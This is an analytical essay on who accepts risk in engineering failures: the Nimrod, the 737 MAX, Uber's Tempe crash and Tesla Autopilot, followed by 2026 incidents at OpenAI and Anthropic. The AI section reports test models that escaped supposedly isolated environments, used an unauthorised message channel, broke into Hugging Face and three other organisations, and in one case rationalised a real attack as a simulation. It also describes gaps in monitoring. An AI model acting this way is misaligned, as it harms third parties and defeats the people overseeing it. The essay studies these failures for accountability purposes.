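An RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe, as Charles Haddon-Cave explained in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The British government had commissioned him to investigate the wider causes. Much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), concerns the aircraft's safety case, which the contractor BAE Systems drew up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

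The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE still left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning they needed more work, and 30% "Unclassified". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces part of the report's summary, gives these figures and adds that H73, the fire hazard around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified.

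At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly and that they could sign it off. Both signed it off without checking it adequately. The project team trusted that BAE had dealt with the dangers and that QinetiQ would notice any gaps, while QinetiQ trusted BAE's account of its own work. The project team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

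On paper, people with authority had accepted the risk. But they had no sound assessment of it, so this was hardly the "informed decision" in ISO's definition. BAE's engineers had listed the risk as H73, and anyone who read the file carefully could have seen that it was unresolved.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Some clinical safety officers now make much the same argument about old hospital software. People who accept this argument are less likely to read a list of open hazards, because they already believe the system is safe.

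The people who set the budget did not have to sign for H73, but they influenced how much time others had to examine it. *The Nimrod Review* describes a goal of cutting the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years, and a 1998 airworthiness review that had already warned of low staffing and "perceived overstretch". According to Bruxelles2 (2009), a defence news site, Haddon-Cave held about ten people responsible. Five worked for the ministry, including two four-star generals, and five for the two companies. Holding individuals responsible in this way is close to what Thompson recommends for the problem of many hands.

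The crew could not have learned from the safety case that H73 might kill them, because the project team had rated the risk as tolerable. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists "lack of vital operator input" among the faults Haddon-Cave identified in safety cases; the people who fly and maintain an aircraft may know, for example, where it leaks.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

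Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable than earlier 737s in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

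The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. It concludes that Boeing withheld crucial information and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, failed to supervise the company properly. The report's language is angry and only one party's staff wrote it, but it cites Boeing's own documents for most of the important facts.

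The FAA certifies aircraft but delegates much of the checking to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who know the aircraft well and act on the agency's behalf. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing didn't adequately change the design, and the representative didn't tell the FAA about these concerns.

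The FAA signed the MAX's certificate in March 2017. Boeing had changed MCAS during flight tests, after analyzing what would happen if parts of the system failed, and had decided that it did not need to repeat the analysis. Its hazard table still gave the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the aircraft's controls. The FAA therefore certified the final design partly on an analysis of an earlier one. Boeing reviewed this work in December 2018 and found no breach of the FAA's rules. If that is right, an official can follow the rules and still accept a risk that nobody has correctly described.

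### Pilots as a safeguard

Boeing expected pilots to recognise and correct an MCAS failure. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of failure within four seconds. In late 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA or the airlines, and the committee found no evidence that it had. The chief project engineer for the MAX told the committee that he learned of the result only in 2020, while preparing for his interview.

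One pilot's bad session doesn't prove that most pilots would have failed, and the FAA's administrator later pointed out that pilots already trained for a similar failure of the controls. But the session contradicted an assumption the design depended on, and Boeing could have repeated the session with more pilots fairly cheaply.

Most of the airlines' pilots did not know that MCAS existed, which put them in a worse position than the test pilot. The passengers, who had as much to lose, knew even less. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's approval, on the grounds that unnecessary information might confuse them. In November 2018 a Boeing official told representatives of American Airlines pilots that the trained pilot was part of the system. One of them replied that the Lion Air crew hadn't even known the software was on the aircraft.

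### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned MCAS. It also assessed the danger with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which estimates how many further accidents to expect if a fleet flies without a fix. This is probably the clearest acceptance of a residual risk in the four cases, because the FAA knew the aircraft had a dangerous fault and had the authority to ground the fleet, but decided not to.

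The person deciding can use an estimate like this only if she also knows how long the fix will take. At the November meeting, a Boeing official predicted "maybe six weeks-ish". Suppose the unrepaired fleet would have had one crash every three years on average (an invented figure). The chance of a crash would then be about 4% over six weeks, and about 9% over the fifteen weeks that passed before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. An official who had accepted 4% based on Boeing's schedule would not thereby have accepted 9%, and should have had to decide again when the six weeks ran out.

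Ali Bahrami, the FAA's most senior safety official, defended the decision. The committee's staff asked him whether, after the Lion Air crash, he had seen serious warning signs in the reliance on a single sensor, the lack of a risk assessment for the redesigned MCAS and a warning light that didn't work on most MAX aircraft. He said he had not, because the design relied on the pilots to intervene. In an earlier report, quoted by Good Morning America, the committee said that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety".

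That is a fair description, although regulators always gamble to some extent when they leave a machine with a known fault in service. Pilots also knew more by then, since MCAS had become public knowledge. The stronger criticism is that the FAA was relying on pilots to catch the failure without having the simulator result, which Boeing had on file. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

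### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

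The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then at various times as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Whenever the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had also given it no way to anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash.

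The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one command over a conflicting one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo found a way to run both systems together.

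Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for all this. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person. It described this as an operational decision that let it use more test vehicles. People who would have argued about a change to the software may not have noticed that this staffing change also carried a risk to accept, as when the manager of the hypothetical hospital moved the radiologists.

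Uber had some warning of the risks. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its rule against using phones, although it seldom reviewed its in-car camera recordings. It also trained its drivers to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about a hazard that its software could not anticipate. But the division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety, and nobody worked full-time on combining what several people at Uber knew about different parts of the risk.

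Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, so no state official had to examine Uber's plans or decide whether the risk was low enough. The state could have required such a review. California required a permit before testing, and its officials could ask for more information before granting one. Herzberg had no say either. She was not a customer and had not agreed to any test.

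### Who was prosecuted

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The board listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

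Only the driver faced criminal charges. KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019) reports that a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). In 2020 prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

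NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the arguments in court. Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television programme played on a different phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because leaving her alone in the car made a crash only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

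Vasquez resembles the person in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but not completely. She broke a rule she knew, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. But the board also cites research consistently showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had no authority over the emergency braking or whether anyone sat beside her. It seems equally right to hold her responsible for looking away and Uber's managers responsible for a test whose safety depended on her never looking away.

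The prosecutors had to consider whether Uber had committed a crime, and a company can take a foolish risk without committing one, so the outcome doesn't prove that they thought Uber had behaved well. But anyone who knew only the result of the criminal case would conclude that the driver had decided to take the risk.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury divided the blame for a similar crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

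In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was ordered to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

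The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the appeal, lists the case as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber objects that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or, if it upholds Tesla's liability, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

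Tesla had reason to know that drivers might stop paying attention. In 2016 a man in Florida had died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation, and it urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to get better at detecting when drivers weren't engaged. Tesla argued in its defence that it shouldn't be blamed for what a distracted driver did. McGee knew that he was using Autopilot, but Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car, and nobody had asked them whether Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive was good enough.

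A jury decides who must pay, so its verdict doesn't establish who accepted the risk. The finding that Tesla was 33% responsible doesn't identify the engineer or executive who decided that Autopilot's warnings were sufficient, or show whether that person had seen an estimate of how many bystanders would die. The punitive damages suggest that the jurors thought Tesla had been worse than careless, but they don't identify who made that decision either. A researcher trying to find out who accepted the risk would learn more from the internal documents and testimony at the trial than from the verdict.

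Companies can also easily avoid trials of this kind by settling. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement that would have kept its case from reaching a jury. American law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil claim for damages, so the investigators who know most about how a company came to run a risk may be unable to help a court decide who should pay for it.

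### The patterns across the cases

| Case | The decision that let the risk continue | What the decision lacked | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | The project team signed off the safety case and rated the hazard tolerable | A proper assessment of the fire hazard | About ten people at the ministry and two companies |
| 737 MAX | The FAA certified the aircraft, then let it fly after the first crash | The simulator result | Boeing and the FAA, according to the committee |
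| Tempe | Uber reduced the number of people in each car | An adequate assessment of the risk to other road users | The safety driver, in the criminal courts |
| Benavides v. Tesla | The verdict identifies no single decision | Unknown from the verdict | The driver for 67%, Tesla for 33% |

In the first three cases, someone in the organisations had information that should have changed the decision, but the person deciding either didn't receive it or gave it too little weight. BAE had a list of open hazards, Boeing had the simulator result, and Uber had the names of 18 drivers who had used their phones. An organisation can therefore have the facts about a risk in its files without anyone having made an informed decision to accept it.

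In the three cases with automation, the company also counted on a person to step in when the machine failed, without enough evidence that the person would succeed. The ambient scribe's supplier relied on clinicians in the same way. The Nimrod's crew, by contrast, were not a safeguard against the fuel leak and could do little once the fire had started.

Blame falls on the nearest human less regularly than Elish's examples might suggest. It did in Tempe, but Haddon-Cave criticised generals and company staff, and the House committee rejected attempts to blame the MAX's pilots. Much of the difference probably arose because Haddon-Cave and the committee's staff could examine years of decisions, whereas prosecutors in Arizona had to prove that a particular defendant had committed a crime.

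Not all of the cases involved concealment either. BAE misled its customer and Boeing withheld information from its regulator, but according to the NTSB, Uber's main failing was that it hadn't properly examined the risk. A rule requiring companies to disclose what they know would have helped more with the MAX than with the test car, because Uber first needed someone to find out what there was to disclose.

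### Failures only, and with hindsight

Investigators study accidents, so they see only the decisions that ended badly. Suppose 1,000 projects each run a serious risk, and in 900 of them nobody records accepting it. If 1% of each group has a fatal accident, investigators will find nine accidents without a record and one with. The records made no difference in this example, but investigators might conclude that missing records cause accidents. Four famous cases can't show how often organisations run risks without a proper decision, or how much safer those organisations would be if someone had to sign.

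The NHS figures help with the first question because Oskrochi and colleagues didn't choose hospitals on the basis of accidents. Most deployments had no safety case on file from the hospital, so poor records are common even where nothing has visibly gone wrong. It is therefore more likely that the four cases had typical records and were just unlucky. The figures also weaken any claim that bad paperwork usually leads to disaster.

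Investigators can sometimes compare an accident with a similar failure that ended safely. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the others how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain reported only some of the warnings and didn't mention that the crew had cut the power. The earlier flight gave investigators evidence that pilots could handle the failure, but that two pilots might not manage it without help.

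Hindsight is hard to remove from these judgments. H73 stands out on a list of hazards once you know that it killed 14 people, but the project team saw it among many others. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash in Tempe was "predictable and avoidable", a judgment that is easier to make after the crash. Some of the evidence against Uber also relies on hindsight. Volvo ran its simulations afterwards, with perfect sensors, so Uber did not have the results when it switched off the braking. Uber also had a real technical reason for switching it off.

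Other evidence isn't affected, because it existed before anyone was hurt. Boeing's test pilot took ten seconds to respond in 2012. Uber had already fired nine drivers for using phones. BAE had marked hazards as open years before the fire. An investigator can ask whether these facts should have made a careful person stop and decide, without mentioning the accident. In Uber's case they fairly clearly should have, because the company had just removed the second person from each car and should have checked how often the remaining one looked at a phone.

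Hindsight makes a risk look larger and a decision look more foolish than they did at the time, so we should be cautious in judging whether Uber's or the FAA's choices were acceptable. It has less effect on whether a named person had the authority to decide, saw a risk estimate and signed it. That is a matter of record, and the answer would be the same if Herzberg had crossed the road safely.

Investigators worried about hindsight bias could test for it. They could mix the safety documents Uber had in February 2018 with those of several companies whose test cars had killed nobody, remove the names, and ask experienced safety engineers which programmes they would have stopped. If the engineers couldn't pick out Uber's, the investigators should be slower to blame its managers for failing to see the danger. If the engineers would have stopped most of the programmes, the other companies would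 have reason to worry too.

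## Incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Outside investigators examined the Nimrod fire and the 737 MAX crashes, but when AI models broke into other companies' computers in 2026, most of what the public learned came from the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both disclosed a good deal that embarrassed them, but much less about who had decided to accept the risk.

### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

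In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards for the tests and relied on an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out through flaws in the surrounding software and searched for anything that would help them pass the tests.

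Developers have a sound reason to test models without safeguards. With safeguards on, they can't tell whether a model is harmless or merely restrained, and someone may find a way around the restraint after release. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic making a similar point about its own tests, that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. But with the safeguards off, the risk was acceptable only if the tests were isolated, and that isolation had failed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

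| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A model exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and models reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to one of the cyberattack tests | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal service failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Incident responders, whose leaders didn't know about the message channel or its significance |
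| 7 July | The tests resumed | As above |
| 11–13 July | The models compromised parts of Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public, though not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its tests to the break-in | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face that day |

On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue, knowing that models were using the channel and moving around the network in ways nobody had intended. This advice is the closest thing in this account to a risk acceptance. OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or whether they could have stopped the test themselves. If they had that authority, they accepted a risk they had badly underestimated; otherwise, someone else may have accepted it on their advice, or it may not have been accepted by anyone.

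The restart on 7 July was another chance to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. By then staff had found a serious intrusion and repaired the damage, but the incident-response leaders still didn't know what the on-call staff had learned ten days earlier. They treated the problem as a broken service that had been fixed, when it was a group of models that kept finding ways out.

OpenAI's technical report doesn't identify who approved the test conditions. Its sections on the test environment, the response and the planned reforms name no person or committee that agreed to run the models with safeguards disabled. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time, but not who made that trade-off. The report mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, but as part of the process that reviewed the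 investigation and the repairs. OpenAI now intends to clarify who can stop a test or approve its restart, which suggests that this wasn't clear enough in July.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but whoever approved these tests went ahead without running it on them. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with the technical report, the monitoring OpenAI now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though hindsight may have influenced that estimate.

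The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They also got into a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used a user's account on a third, unnamed service. OpenAI was harmed too, since the models broke into its own research systems and it delayed its largest training run. But OpenAI had chosen to run the tests, and the other organisations didn't know about them.

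On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including the details of the attack, and for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Others had already taken the risk on his behalf, and he could only negotiate afterwards. Even a rule like the Pentagon's on concurrence wouldn't have helped him, because it gives outsiders no say.

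### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's models carry filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August Risk Report. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious traffic.

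Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped someone planning an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

When Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, the filters were still off and nobody had noticed. The report rated the risk of its models helping with biological and chemical weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic revised its February rating to low. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the revised rating applies to weapons that already exist, not new kinds. Neither rating is a number, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic now thinks the risk was twice as high as it had believed or fifty times as high.

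Anthropic also admits that the February report had not considered that misuse could happen on the feedback platforms. Checking every channel on the company's list wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the platforms weren't on it. Anyone who relied on the filters when deciding that the models were safe enough had a description that was wrong for 50,000 people. The correction improved the record, but it came after the gap had closed, when it was too late for anyone to refuse the risk.

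Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors and staff had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can fix them. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

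The red-teaming conversations are the weak point. Anthropic named a red-teaming job as a likely way for an attacker to gain access, since the attacker could ask about weapons repeatedly and appear to be doing the work. If 5 of the 378 conversations came from such a person, and staff drew their 30 from those 378, there is about a 66% chance that the 30 would include none of the 5. Reading all 378 would have taken longer, but 378 is a small number compared with 133 million exchanges.

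In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Mythos Preview ran without biological filters for about two of the weeks they had access. Anthropic contained the problem impressively fast, within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had not detected it itself.

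Anthropic concludes that the filter gap very probably didn't raise the real-world risk, but it now considers other gaps like it more likely. The second conclusion seems more important for anyone accepting a risk, because it applies to safeguards that Anthropic still believes are working. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also worries about other gaps and about how long such mistakes last, but credits the company for revealing failures it didn't have to disclose.

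### Break-ins from a partner's test environment

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. This happened in six runs, four of them against the same organisation, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. The earliest incident was in April.

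Anthropic had hired the company Irregular to help with these tests. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and their instructions told them that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they did have access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. If each company thought the other had cut off the test environment from the internet, they made much the same mistake as the organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case. The public accounts don't establish which company was supposed to check, so it isn't possible to tell whether either knowingly accepted the risk of an open connection.

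The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for one of its tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Somebody at the institute presumably decided to allow that access, whereas apparently nobody made that decision for Irregular's environment.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its monitoring had missed tests, especially those run by outside partners. The company had watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

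Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. About one run in 23,500 was involved in a break-in. If Anthropic had sampled a hypothetical 1% of the runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs involved. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been slightly less than half.

None of the three organisations had noticed the break-ins, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. They might never have learned of them if Anthropic hadn't gone looking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the companies on Monday 27 July, but The Record reports that it still hadn't contacted one of them when it disclosed the incidents that Thursday. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations, which may be what they want, but their customers therefore can't find out from Anthropic whether the break-ins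 affected them.

### Casar's questions

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pressed Anthropic on who had known. In a letter of 10 August, he and other members of Congress asked 17 questions and requested the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient and asked for full answers by 15 September (Casar, 2026). The table compares some of the questions with what Anthropic had disclosed by 2 September.

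| Question | Position on 2 September |
|---|---|
| When did Anthropic learn of the incidents? | After it began its review on 23 July, about three months after the first one |
| Had anyone warned the company of this risk? | Not fully answered, according to Casar |
| Did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular notice anything odd before 23 July? | Not addressed, according to Casar |
| When must staff tell senior leaders, the affected parties or the government? | Not fully answered, according to Casar |
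| How often had models used inside Anthropic gone beyond their permitted limits in the past year, and whom did it tell? | Not addressed, according to Casar |
| Were the models being monitored? | Partly: Anthropic's post of 31 August describes after-the-fact reviews of samples |

Casar is a critic, and his summary of the reply isn't neutral. Anthropic did tell him, for example, that Mythos 5 had recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if its environment was real, and had then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

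Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold the logs, which could identify the victims or help attackers. Security seems a weaker reason for withholding the rules on when staff must tell senior leaders or victims. Those rules would show whether an engineer who noticed strange network traffic in April was supposed to report it, and to whom. Outsiders know about OpenAI's late-May sighting because OpenAI published it. Without an answer to Casar's question about the months before 23 July, they can't tell whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen something similar.

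Casar was also dissatisfied with OpenAI, saying in a 2 September press release that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the company's investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

### Three different failures

These failures can be told apart by whether reading everything in the company's files would have helped the person deciding. For Anthropic's filters, it probably wouldn't have. The files described filters that blocked dangerous requests, and the setting that switched them off had also stopped the system from recording the evidence. Whoever accepted the risk relied on a false description that everyone believed. A signature or another meeting wouldn't have corrected it, but a routine test might have. Each week, staff could have used every channel to send a request that the filters should block, and investigated whenever one got an answer.

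For OpenAI, reading the files would have helped a lot. An internal team had seen the unauthorised messages in late May, and on-call staff had seen them on 27 June. The leaders who responded in July had more authority than these employees but knew less. Boeing had the same problem with its simulator result, although the FAA was a separate organisation, while OpenAI's leaders worked for the same company as the people who knew. The remedy is to let the people who see the warning stop the test, or to make sure the warning reaches someone who can. Letting them stop it will produce some false alarms, and a research team that loses a week's work to one will complain. That still seems acceptable when the test involves a model that was built to attack computers and is running with its safeguards off.

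Even with better files and faster alerts, a well-informed leader at OpenAI would have been deciding on behalf of Hugging Face without its consent. OpenAI could hardly have sought that consent in advance, since almost any company connected to the internet might have been the target. It is similarly impractical to ask everyone who flies in an airliner or lives near a reactor, so governments have a regulator decide for them. No regulator had to approve these tests. A developer could at least promise beforehand to notify, within a fixed number of days, anyone its models harm and to pay for the damage, so that outsiders wouldn't have to bargain afterwards.

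The failures can also combine, as they did when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. Its leaders believed a false description because the people who could have corrected it hadn't reached them, and this exposed Hugging Face.

### What the companies' own reports may leave out

Both companies deserve credit for what they published. Anthropic found and announced three break-ins that the victims had missed, and publicly corrected its earlier safety rating. OpenAI published the dates on which its staff had missed or misjudged the warnings, which gave its critics their best evidence. Penalising such disclosures too heavily would favour developers that never look for incidents, because a company that hadn't reviewed its 141,006 runs could have truthfully said that it knew of none.

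But a company that writes its own report decides which questions to answer. OpenAI presents its technical report as an account of technical lessons, and says it is separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents, which determine who could have stopped the tests. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI writes in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but writes "could have" in the technical report of the same day. The second wording describes a possibility without admitting a fault. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the models.

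Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a Claude model compare the draft with internal records, and the model rated that incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. It suggested that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. To its credit, Anthropic published the criticism, but readers still don't know what happened or who had accepted the risk. Claude is also an odd choice of independent reviewer, which the model itself noted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but hadn't done so.

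Outside reviewers help only with the questions they are allowed to examine. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days in total, and gave them more than a thousand transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 copies of the models, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That is far more than OpenAI's own table of events conveys.

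However, OpenAI limited the reviewers' investigation to 26 June to 13 July, so it covered neither the late-May warning nor OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without saying so. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, although they stand by their findings. Their report is probably the best public source on what the models did, but it wasn't designed to find out which humans had known.

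METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). To trace who accepted the risk, investigators would also need staff messages and interviews. A state government may get some of this evidence first. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack in the week the company published its report, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Those documents could include the late-May team's messages and any reply.

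## Surveys and experiments: whether exposed people know what was accepted

Subpoenas may reveal what OpenAI's staff knew when they restarted their tests, but researchers have to ask the people exposed to an AI system what they know. Surveys have covered clinicians who use AI tools, drivers of partly automated cars, and patients. There is much less evidence on bystanders, such as pedestrians near driverless cars.

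### Clinicians who work with the tools

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch an AI tool's errors, so clinicians need to know its limits. The developer may be required to describe those limits in the instructions, but surveys tend to ask clinicians about AI in general, not whether they know what the instructions contain.

*Healthcare providers' perception and knowledge of the use of artificial intelligence* covers 494 health workers in Limbe and Buea, Cameroon. Of these, 261 had used AI tools in their work, and 281 scored 5 or less out of 11 on a short test about AI in healthcare. These groups total 542, so at least 48 people were in both. A review of research on mental health clinicians, *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, likewise finds that many had little training and were unsure how AI systems worked.

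Clinicians who use a tool notice some of its limits. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors whose clinics used AI to sort chest X-rays pointed out that it couldn't compare an X-ray with earlier ones, so it would still highlight an area as abnormal when a patient's lung infection was clearing up.

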